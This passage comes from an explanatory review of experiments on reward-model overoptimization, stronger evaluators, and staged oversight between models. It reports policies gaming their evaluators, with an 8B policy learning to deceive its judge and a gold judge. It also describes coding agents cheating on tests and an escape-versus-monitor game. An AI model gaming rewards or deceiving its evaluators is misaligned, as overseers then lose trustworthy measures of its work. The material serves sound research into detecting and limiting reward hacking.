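The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000.

For both methods, $\beta$ falls smoothly as the evaluator grows, roughly linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fits every evaluator, so the whole benefit of a larger one comes from the smaller $\beta$, which makes the peak later and higher. The evaluators range from 1/400 to 2.5 times the policy's parameter count, and the trend does not seem to change when the evaluator becomes larger than the policy.

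The researchers interpret $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as two kinds of evaluator error. They attribute the slow start partly to the noise behind the optimizer's curse. Normally distributed noise can't make the gold score fall, so the evaluators must have other errors too. The researchers suspect that these arise mostly on answers unlike those in the evaluator's training data. For instance, if an evaluator has learned from examples where the longer answer was always better, a policy can keep lengthening its answers long after this stops improving them.

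These curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much messier. One prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten samples, a 12-million-parameter evaluator picks "A sponge", which the gold model scores at 0.48. From 100, it picks an answer about a tornado, which it scores at 0.90 but the gold model scores at −0.34. From 30,000, it picks an answer about potholes, which the gold model scores at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model also scores some answers oddly, and the experiment treats those scores as correct.

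### A larger policy against the same reward model

To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues kept a 12-million-parameter evaluator and replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the difference between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster. The larger policy also had a lower KL distance after a given number of training steps. A 3-billion-parameter evaluator gave similar results.

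This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gap determines how soon the peak comes, at least when the gap is measured as a parameter ratio. Going from the smaller policy to the larger one raised the ratio from 100 to 500 and barely moved the peak. By the researchers' own trend, raising the ratio by the same factor with a smaller evaluator would have made the peak come sooner. One explanation they consider is that reinforcement learning mostly reweights answers the initial policy could already give, and that a larger policy is just better at imitating the human demonstrations it started from. In the earlier worked example, the larger policy would then write better ordinary answers without writing exploits more often.

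They are careful about how far this goes. They tried only two policy sizes and say that a closer look might reveal trends they missed. They used mostly default settings for reinforcement learning. And they expect none of their policies to have been powerful enough to manipulate the evaluator actively, so the formulas may break down for policies that are. (Wang adds that the policy-size result contradicts other internal findings at OpenAI, but in the original paper that warning belongs to a different result, about how much data a reward model needs before it beats chance.)

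In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) got the same result with larger models. They trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with a fairly weak LLM checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they measured the share of the checker's newly accepted criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. That share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for every policy, although the larger policies gave better answers by the panel's standards.

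*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct alignment methods in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. These methods fit the policy to people's preferences without a separate reward model, so a larger policy doesn't face a relatively weaker evaluator. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites the study for the finding that the largest model overoptimized less than the smallest, which seems to favour larger policies but tells us little about the gap.

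### Written rewards and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that stronger policies often did exploit a fixed evaluator more. Their evaluators were handwritten formulas. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks (road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and paired each with a "true" reward used only for checking. A faulty reward might give one goal too little weight, replace the goal with a related quantity or, in the traffic task, measure only part of the road. They then trained policy networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

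In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the policy grew, and in four of those five it dropped suddenly at some size. The clearest example involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward is for short journey times, and the faulty one is for high average speed, a similar-sounding goal. Small networks learned to merge, slowing the cars on the highway a little. Larger networks learned to stop their own car on the ramp and never merge. The highway cars greatly outnumber the ones on the ramp and no longer have to slow down, so the average speed goes up, but the cars stuck on the ramp never finish their journeys.

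The experiments also made policies more capable in ways other than enlarging the network. When the policy could control its cars' acceleration more finely, the proxy score stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the epidemic task, giving the policy better information through more infection testing had a similar but smaller effect. One of the Riverraid rewards, which put too little weight on flying smoothly, is listed among the four that did no damage as networks grew, but longer training against it raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. This fits the suggestion from Go that practice against one fixed target can matter separately from ability.

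Some of these drops look more like exploitation than others. In the insulin task, the faulty reward formula measures the patient's health risk, and the true reward is the cost of treatment, based on $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks kept the patient safer but spent more on insulin than the avoided emergencies saved. This counts as a failure only because the researchers chose cost as the true goal, to represent a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both hospital use and restrictions low on average. This counts as a failure because the true reward also included political cost, which the formula left out. In both tasks, the policy did very well on what the formula measured, and the error was in what the formula omitted. Human models can leave things out too.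 But a formula has no capability for a policy to exceed, so these experiments test whether stronger policies exploit a fixed evaluator more, and can't test whether a stronger evaluator would have helped.

The suddenness is probably the most worrying part for anyone relying on trends. Before the threshold, a larger network does a little better on both rewards or a little worse on one, and the curve gives no sign that the next larger network will stop its cars on the ramp. Checking beforehand that the two rewards agree would not have helped either. They were positively correlated in every case except the merging task, and the true reward still fell. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network, but each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

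Newer studies of language models disagree on whether larger or stronger models hack more. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended training with a hacking rate of 8%, while models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families reached 45 to 50%. The small model had also learned much less about what its evaluator rewarded. *SpecBench* (2026), which measures cheating by coding agents, found that stronger models cheat less, though even the strongest cheat somewhat. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that hacking declines with size in models that answer questions about images, but a 32-billion-parameter model still hacked 11.9% of the time with the better of two reward designs.

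The race between honest work and exploits described earlier explains the coding result. Nearly all the models in *SpecBench* pass the visible tests, which are the proxy score. A strong model can do this by writing a program that works, which also passes the hidden tests, while a weaker model has to patch together something that handles the visible cases. On the highway ramp, honest work couldn't earn the top score, because stopping gives a higher average speed than the merging that smaller networks learned. So a more capable policy may well exploit less when good work can earn the top score, and more when it can't. Either case could apply to a learned human model, depending on how well it recognizes excellent work.

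### Language-model judges of creative writing

Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of both the policy and the evaluator, using more recent models, all from the Qwen3 family. The task was writing short stories. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of stories from Reddit to predict which story got more votes. Its predictions match the votes on 79% of pairs it hadn't seen. They then used its verdicts to train smaller judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

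Each size of judge came in two versions. The "Answer-Only" judge reads two stories and outputs A or B, and the researchers trained it on the correct letter. The "Thinking" judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and they trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and wrote two new stories for each prompt. The judge picked the better story, and training made that story more likely and the other less likely. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and training skipped the pair if the two verdicts favored different stories. The researchers saved sample stories every ten steps for about 460 steps, then had the gold judge compare them to give each policy an Elo rating at each stage.

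The experiments on policy size all used a 4-billion-parameter judge. Under the Thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run. This looks like the pattern the objection predicts, with the stronger policy finding the judge's errors sooner. The largest policy still reached the highest peak, so it would be the best choice if each run were stopped at its peak.

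Under the Answer-Only judge, larger policies got higher gold ratings throughout the range. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450, close to the end of training, so nobody knows whether it would have declined later.

The two judges have the same number of parameters and scored the same policies, so a gap in parameters can't explain why the largest policy declined early only under the Thinking judge. Accuracy makes the decline even harder to explain by a capability gap, because the Thinking judge is the more accurate of the two on the held-out pairs, which would make the gap smaller.

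The early peak also doesn't clearly contradict Gao and colleagues' results or prove the objection, because the two experiments located their peaks differently. Gao and colleagues used KL distance, while Raychev and colleagues used training steps. If the 8-billion-parameter policy changes more per step, it could peak after fewer steps but at the same KL distance as the others. The surviving KL records from the newer experiment are too incomplete to check this. Each curve also comes from a single training run, and Raychev and colleagues say only that larger policies *may* exploit weaknesses sooner.

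Once the policy does start exploiting the judge, the curves look much as expected. In one run with a policy and a Thinking judge of 4 billion parameters each, the policy's rating according to its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460. Its gold rating fell from 803 to 501 over the same period. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions compare.)

Raychev and colleagues also kept the policy at 4 billion parameters and varied the judge. As in the earlier experiment, making the judge larger than the policy still helped. With Answer-Only judges, the best gold rating rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,549 with 8 billion and 1,719 with 14 billion. Larger Thinking judges also helped, but less regularly, and the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

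When the researchers fitted one formula to all the results with Answer-Only judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of about 176. If only the capability gap mattered, a larger judge would raise the rating and a larger policy would lower it. But a larger policy writes better stories to begin with, so its rating can rise even if it also exploits the judge more, and the ratings don't separate these effects.

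### Accuracy on a test set and usefulness in training

Thinking judges always beat Answer-Only judges of the same size on the test set, but they were usually worse at training policies. In seven of eight combinations of policy and judge size, the policy reached a higher peak when trained with the Answer-Only judge. The average lead was 126 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight combinations, the lead was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. Within a single Thinking judge's training, too, the version saved after 250 steps, which was 79.2% accurate, trained a better policy than the version saved after 300 steps, which was 82.3% accurate.

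Part of the reason must be that the test set consists of stories by people, while a judge in training reads stories by a policy that keeps changing in response to its verdicts. A second reason would hold even if the stories were the same. Let $\Delta$ be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the better story than that of the worse one. If the judge picks the right story, the policy's loss is $-\ln \sigma(b\Delta)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $b$ is a training setting. If it picks the wrong one, the loss is $-\ln \sigma(-b\Delta)$. The gradients of the two losses differ by

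$$b\,\nabla\Delta$$

which is larger for some pairs of stories than for others and points in different directions. So two judges that make equally many mistakes can push a policy to quite different places, depending on which pairs they get wrong. A judge with scattered errors may do little harm, while one whose errors all favour the same cheap trick will teach that trick.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports this for ordinary reward models. Accuracy on the prompts of a standard benchmark poorly predicted which reward model would train the better policy, and the correlation was negative. Accuracy on the training prompts was a better predictor, particularly when the measure accounted for how harmful each error would be. Gao and colleagues had earlier found weak evidence to the contrary, that reward models with the same test loss hold up equally well under optimization. But their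 test data came from the same policy they then optimized, which may be why test loss was more predictive.

This comparison doesn't establish that reasoning makes judges worse, because the researchers also trained the two versions differently. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with severe reward hacking under judges that don't reason.

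The gold judge is the weakest point of the experiment. It is an Answer-Only model from the same family as the smaller judges and supplied all their labels, so it may share blind spots with the Answer-Only ones in particular. A different, much larger model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and preferred the Answer-Only story in 42 of them, which is no better than chance. In the setting with 4 billion parameters on each side, 94% of the stories from the top-rated Answer-Only policy began with the same line. People who voted for varied stories on Reddit would presumably not have wanted such repetition. Some of the improvement in gold ratings could therefore come from policies exploiting the gold judge.

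### A design that separates the gap from the judge

In most experiments a better judge also means a smaller capability gap, so either could explain why a better judge stays reliable longer. Wang tried to separate the two effects by training two policies of different strength against overlapping sets of judges. When the gap is the same, a weak policy with a mediocre judge should behave like a stronger policy with a better judge if the gap matters, but the better judge should stay more reliable if the judge's own quality matters.

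The task is the maths problems described earlier, and the policies have 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The main results concern how far the judge comes to accept wrong solutions. Wang measures this with a *fooled fraction*,

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

where $F$ is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts and $F_0$ is that share before training. A judge that starts by accepting 36% of wrong solutions and ends up accepting 78% has a fooled fraction of about 0.65. *Onset* is the training step at which $h$ first reaches 0.5 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The *plateau* is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

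Before running most of the experiment, Wang picked two pairs of policy–judge combinations to compare. The two combinations in each pair have roughly similar gaps, but the weaker policy is further behind its judge. A negative gap means that the judge is ahead of the policy, and by Wang's formula all the gaps below are negative.

| | Pair 1: 0.5B policy, 3B judge | Pair 1: 1.5B policy, 7B judge | Pair 2: 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | Pair 2: 1.5B policy, 3B judge |
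|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | −2.40 | −1.49 | −1.76 | −0.99 |
| Judge's AUC | 0.844 | 0.873 | 0.740 | 0.808 |
| Onset (steps) | 26 | 90 | 19 | 37 |
| Plateau | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

In the first pair, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy is further behind its judge, but it fooled it 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy did, and about twice as thoroughly. If the capability gap determined the timing, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long as the larger one. In the second pair, the policy further behind its judge also fooled it sooner, by a factor of 1.9. In both pairs, the judge with the higher AUC took longer to fool.

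The direction of the effect is well supported, but the factor of 3.5 depends somewhat on the threshold and the unit of measurement. The 7-billion-parameter judge levels off at a fooled fraction of about 0.4, just under the threshold of 0.5, so its runs crossed the threshold late and by chance, and one of the four never did. With a threshold of 0.3, the onsets are 17 and 45 steps, a factor of 2.6. Measured by KL distance instead of steps, the factor is 2.3.

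Across all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between the judge's initial AUC and the plateau is −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so judges that start out more accurate tend to end up less fooled. The correlation between the capability gap and the plateau, with the sign used here, is 0.30 (interval −0.34 to 0.80). This is the direction expected if the objection is right, but it could easily be chance. For onset, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

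Wang explains why this result doesn't show that the judge's quality matters more than the gap. Wang's formula for the gap compares the judge's AUC with the policy's accuracy, which takes only two values because there are only two policies. Ordering the seven combinations that use the smaller policy by gap therefore gives the same list as ordering them by AUC, and the same is true of the five that use the larger policy. The two explanations differ only in how they interleave these lists. The 95% interval for how much more strongly the plateau correlates with AUC than with the gap runs from zero to 0.95. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the combinations share judges and policies and so aren't 12 independent results. Adding more judges wouldn't help much, but adding more policies would, because each new policy shifts the gap for every judge at once.

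The AUC also depends on the policy, because Wang measures it on that policy's solutions. For all four judges that trained both policies, it is lower on the larger policy's solutions. The 3-billion-parameter judge, for instance, has an AUC of 0.844 for the smaller policy and 0.808 for the larger, and its initial rate of accepting wrong solutions rises from 27% to 36%. The stronger policy's mistakes are evidently harder to spot, which is one of the concerns about the capability gap, so this measure of the judge's quality already reflects part of the gap.

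In these figures, the larger policy makes fewer but more convincing mistakes, so the judge accepts nearly as many of them in total as it does from the smaller policy. At the start of training against the 3-billion-parameter judge, about 76% of the smaller policy's solutions are wrong and the judge accepts 27% of those, or 20% of all solutions. For the larger policy, 49% are wrong and the judge accepts 36% of those, or 18% of all solutions. The other three shared judges also accept slightly fewer wrong solutions in total from the larger policy. The comparison is rough because Wang sets the acceptance threshold separately for each combination.

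The results after that are mixed. Under the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy reached both thresholds later than the smaller one. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, it reached the higher threshold earlier. The two policies showed no clear difference at the lower threshold, or in the plateau after Wang corrected some misread answers. Under a Llama judge, also with 3 billion parameters, the larger policy took 34 steps to reach the lower threshold and the smaller one took 19. Policy size made little difference under the 1.5-billion-parameter judge. If a stronger policy does exploit the same judge faster, the difference is too small or too irregular to show up in these results.

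The larger problem is that this experiment barely tests the situation the objection is about. Only one judge is smaller than its policy, the 0.6-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, and it solves about as many problems as the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. It also comes from a different model family. Wang compared it with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which has a slightly lower AUC on this policy's solutions. The policy took 18 steps to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3 with the smaller judge and 17 with the larger, and the fraction eventually reached 0.98 and 0.97. These results show no sign of a gap effect, but both final values are so close to the maximum that the plateau could hardly have shown one. An even weaker judge, with 0.5 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.58, below the minimum Wang had set in advance. Kenton and colleagues, whose judge is generally weaker than the policy,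 did find that weakening it further speeds up exploitation, though this again changes the judge's quality along with the gap.

Size is a poor guide to a judge's quality across model families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the plateau for the smaller policy was 0.37 with a Qwen judge, 0.67 with a Llama judge and 0.85 with an OLMo judge. Within each family, though, the larger judge held up better.

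Wang's policies also gained almost nothing from any of the judges, so there is no initial rise of the kind Gao and colleagues measured. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller policy's held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the correct share fell to 2%. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the answer key instead of a judge raised its accuracy by about five percentage points, which shows that this policy was able to improve. The answer key made no clear difference for the smaller policy. The results therefore describe how fast a policy exploits errors that the judge had from the beginning. They cover only small models, one kind of problem and judges that answer without reasoning.

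### How the four studies compare

| Study | What changed | Effect of a stronger evaluator | Effect of a stronger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model from 3M to 3B parameters; policy of 1.2B or 6B | Reference score peaks later and higher | Better start, smaller gain, peak at about the same KL distance |
| Pan and colleagues | Policy's size, training time, precision and information | Not tested, since the evaluators are fixed formulas | True reward falls in 5 of 9 cases, suddenly in 4 |
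| Raychev and colleagues | Judge from 0.6B to 14B; policy from 0.6B to 8B; judge with or without reasoning | Better policies, even when the judge is larger than the policy; less regular for Thinking judges | Higher ratings under Answer-Only judges; earlier decline under Thinking judges |
| Wang | Eight judges from 0.6B to 8B; policy of 0.5B or 1.5B | Policy fools the judge less thoroughly | No consistent effect |

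All three studies that varied the evaluator found that a better one helps, which counts against the idea that only the policy's ability matters. The effect of a stronger policy varies across studies, and even between two judges in the same study. If exploitation depended only on the gap between the two systems, the two right-hand columns would consistently show opposite effects, but they don't. The evaluator's own errors seem to matter more than how far ahead the policy is, at least for the policies tested so far.

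That last condition is a serious limitation. Gao and colleagues tested a policy with 500 times as many parameters as its evaluator, but it was a 6-billion-parameter model from 2022, and they expected it to be incapable of actively manipulating the evaluator. Wang's policies are smaller, and the largest in Raychev and colleagues' experiment has 8 billion parameters. These policies probably found the evaluators' mistakes by trial and error. A policy that deliberately aims for a high score might behave quite differently, and the example of the cars parked on the highway ramp shows that such a change can come without warning.

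## Scaling the human model together with the policy

The objection to human models depends on the policy improving while its evaluator does not. An obvious reply is to improve both, so that as the policy learns to make more convincing mistakes, the evaluator gets better at catching them. If the evaluator improves as fast as the policy under this *co-scaling*, the capability gap never widens.

Developers could do this in several ways. They can pick a stronger evaluator at the start and freeze it as before. They can keep an evaluator of the same size but retrain it on what the policy now writes. Or they can use a series of models, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one until people trust the stronger model to oversee the next.

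### Choosing a stronger evaluator

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the simplest version in their rubric experiments. Their policy answers questions about medicine or science. Each question comes with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an LLM checker marks as met. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the other settings the same. A panel of three frontier models supplied the reference judgments.

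| | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 76% | 92% |
| Newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejects, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejects, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak checker, the proxy score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off, but with the strong checker the two scores stayed close together. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical answers. The policy trained with the weak checker scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong checker was still improving when training ended.

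The researchers conclude that a stronger checker reduces exploitation but doesn't end it. Some of the apparent exploitation that remains may be noise, because a checker that errs at random will keep wrongly accepting new criteria even if the policy isn't exploiting anything. Noise would produce these mistakes at a steady rate, so a rising rate suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the checker's errors.

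The two checkers also made the same kinds of mistakes in almost the same proportions, though the weak checker made about seven times as many. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or discussed the right topic without making the right claim. Strengthening the checker seems to have made its errors rarer without eliminating any kind, so a more capable policy might still find them.

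GPT-4o-mini is probably more capable overall than a 7-billion-parameter policy, yet the policy exploited it more and more. So even a more capable evaluator has to be accurate on the particular judgments that training rewards.

A stronger checker can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. It applies the incomplete rubric more faithfully, and the policy then learns that rubric more thoroughly. Even when the policy was trained with the strong checker, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges who assessed the answers without a rubric preferred the model it started from. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in the data has a positive weight, and many reward an answer for including something, so a policy can often raise its score by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues found that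 gains on those criteria went along with longer answers that made more claims, although this is only a correlation.

Co-scaling also requires knowing when the evaluator has fallen behind, which the proxy score can't show because it keeps rising either way. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that takes little compute and doesn't require a stronger judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and then measure how much less likely the policy is to write those answers when it can't see the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two reached their best values within 100 steps of each other. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training or bring in a better evaluator. But it relies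 on the rubric, so it probably wouldn't detect harm from something the rubric omits.

### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* strengthens the evaluator by making it larger and by letting it reason before it gives a score. A gold judge with 120 billion parameters scored a large set of answers. The researchers trained smaller judges on these scores, then used those judges to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

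Larger judges that didn't reason generally delayed the fall in the gold score and raised its peak, as Gao and colleagues had found for larger reward models. But by the end every policy was severely exploiting its judge, even when that judge was the largest, at 14 billion parameters.

With a reasoning judge of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the policies' gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when the researchers read a sample of answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy, they found that it had learned to deceive its judge and that the same deception worked on the gold judge. The deception still worked after they rewrote the gold judge's instructions to catch it, and it also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark. GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which put the policy just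 behind OpenAI's much stronger o3. The policies trained from two other models didn't do as well on the benchmark.

An 8-billion-parameter policy deceived the gold judge, which had 15 times as many parameters, without ever training against it. The deception may have carried over because the reasoning judges had learned by copying the gold judge's reasoning and so probably shared its blind spots. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without this copying, the policies exploited those judges in the usual way and their scores from the gold judge fell.

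This is a bad sign for human models. In practice, a person replaces the gold judge. A crude human model leads the policy to tricks that a person would often see through, while a very accurate one may lead it to tricks that work on people. The first kind of failure is easier to notice because people can see that something is wrong with the results.

Better agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set didn't guarantee a better evaluator. A 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics written by the gold judge scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement, compared with 85.9 for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. But the gold scores of policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge eventually fell.

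Average agreement may be the wrong target. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces overoptimization to errors among the highest-scoring answers, where the evaluator can't reliably tell an excellent answer from a merely great one. This fits the selection argument, because training moves the policy towards the top of the scale, so mistakes about mediocre answers soon stop mattering. The model that training starts from rarely produces excellent answers, so an evaluator that learns only from its output sees few of the cases that will matter later.

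Stronger evaluators also need more compute. The reasoning judges needed as many machines as the policies they were training. Mahmoud and colleagues say that weak evaluators remain common partly because strong ones are expensive.

### Retraining the evaluator on new outputs

Retraining gives the evaluator practice with the answers that the policy writes now. Gao and colleagues use their formula for reinforcement learning to predict how much this should help. As before, $d$ is the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy. Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and that developers collect new labels and train a new reward model before each round. One round covers a distance of $d/k$ and raises the gold score by

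$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

Since $\ln(d/k) = \ln d - \ln k$, all $k$ rounds together give

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Without the last term, this is the score for a single round over the same distance. Retraining therefore adds

$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and a single reward model, the gold score peaks at 1.36, when $d$ is about 2.7. Covering the same distance in two rounds gives 2.30, in four rounds 3.24 and in eight rounds 4.19. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.94, almost one standard deviation on the gold model's scale.

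The formula implies even larger gains if each round continues to its own peak. The gold score would then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so ten rounds would reach ten times the score of one. Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, because their formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$ and should fail over very short distances. Dividing training into tiny rounds therefore relies on the part of the curve that is least likely to be accurate.

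The best-of-n formula doesn't have this flaw. The same reasoning gives a gold score of $d(\alpha - \beta d/k)$ after $k$ rounds, which never exceeds $\alpha d$. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 4$, the score is 0 after one round, 2 after two and 3 after four, and it approaches 4 with more rounds. In this version, retraining can repair all the damage that $\beta$ describes, but with diminishing returns. Retraining doesn't change $\alpha$ in either version, so it doesn't reduce the loss from ordinary noise in the scores.

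The prediction also assumes that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues base this assumption on how KL divergence grows during their training runs. Each distance is the square root of the KL divergence, so four rounds of 1 nat each add up to a distance of 4, which is 16 nats in total.

A more important assumption is that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. A constant $\alpha$ means that the policy has as much room to improve in the tenth round as in the first, which is unlikely once its answers are good. A constant $\beta$ means that a new reward model of the same size works as well for the improved policy as the old one did for the original. If the objection about the capability gap is right, this won't hold, because a better policy's mistakes should be harder to spot. If $\beta$ rises from round to round, the benefit of retraining shrinks and may disappear. The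 formula can't settle the dispute because it assumes that the policy doesn't outgrow its evaluator. Gao and colleagues left testing these assumptions to later work.

Fresh human labels also bring back the risk that the policy influences the people whose judgments train its evaluator. Developers could limit this risk by collecting each label from someone who has seen none of the policy's earlier answers. That would require many new people, and an answer could still mislead someone reading it for the first time.

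Some methods retrain the evaluator without new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which updates a reward model at every training step. Besides the policy's answer, the reward model receives the policy's *hidden states*, the numbers that its last layer computes while processing the text. These change as the policy changes, so they carry information about how far the policy has moved. For each question, the reward model scores a group of answers and learns from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones, treating the first as better. Only a few small components change, because retraining the whole model at every step would take too much computation.

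On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with R2M had a win rate of 38.2%, compared with 30.2% for the same training with a frozen reward model. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, the win rate was 31.2% instead of 26.0%. Training also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs of answers from 72.3% to 77.4% or 78.6%, depending on the policy. Most of the benefit came from the hidden states. The larger policy's win rate was 31.8% when only the scoring component was updated, without the hidden states, and 26.4% when random noise replaced the hidden states.

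A reward model that learns from its own scores can reinforce its own mistakes. If it gives an answer too much credit for mentioning a goblin, that answer may become the "better" one of its pair, and the update will strengthen the error. The rise in accuracy suggests that this wasn't the main effect in these experiments. But the score now depends partly on the policy's internal state, so training could also raise the score by changing that state instead of improving the answer. The main comparisons are between finished policies, so they don't show whether R2M prevents the eventual fall in quality or only postpones it.

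### Letting each model oversee a slightly stronger one

A weak evaluator that can't oversee a very strong policy may still be able to oversee one slightly stronger than itself. Once people trust that policy, it can oversee the next. Engels and colleagues model this process mathematically, treating each act of oversight as a game between a *Guard*, which oversees, and a *Houdini*, which tries to defeat the oversight.

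"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" assumes that skill at a game depends on general ability in three stages. While a model is too weak to understand the game, a little more general ability doesn't help it. Above some threshold, its domain Elo rises linearly with its general Elo, until it plays perfectly and can't improve further. The Guard (the overseer) and the Houdini (the model trying to evade oversight) have separate lines, and the slope of each is the number of domain Elo points the player gains per point of general Elo.

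Let $\Delta$ be the difference in general Elo between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and $D$ the difference in domain Elo between the same two. Developers divide $\Delta$ into $n$ equal steps. If both slopes are 1, the Houdini's domain lead at every step is

$$D - \Delta + \frac{\Delta}{n}$$

The Elo formula turns this lead into the Guard's chance of winning one step. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole process is

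$$P = \left[\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D - \Delta + \Delta/n)/400}}\right]^n$$

The table shows the results for a general gap of 400 points and two possible domain gaps.

| Steps | Chance of success, domain gap 400 | Chance of success, domain gap 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

With a domain gap of 400, a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched. A single step pits the Guard against a Houdini 400 points stronger, and the Guard wins 9% of the time. With two steps, the Houdini is 200 points stronger at each, so the Guard has a 24% chance of winning each step but only a 6% chance of winning both. Even with infinitely small steps, the Guard would have only a 50% chance at each and would have to win them all. Engels and colleagues prove that when both slopes are 1 and the two gaps are the same, a single step is always best.

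A domain gap of zero means that the game favours the overseer. The first Guard is level with a Houdini 400 general points stronger, so it would lead a Houdini of its own general ability by 400 domain points. Smaller steps therefore help. With two steps, the Guard wins each one 76% of the time and both 58% of the time. With three or more, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. Even in games that overwhelmingly favour the overseer, the best number of steps is only about one per 174 points of general Elo.

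Staged oversight can still help in some games. In the model, it raises the chance of success from about 5% to about 95% for some combinations of capability gaps. But this depends on overseeing being easier than evading oversight when the two systems are equally capable. Leike and colleagues similarly assumed, when they proposed reward modelling, that judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

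Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games between language models. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. They then calculated the chance of success for a general capability gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

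| Game | Chance of successful oversight | Who gains more skill from greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Overseer |
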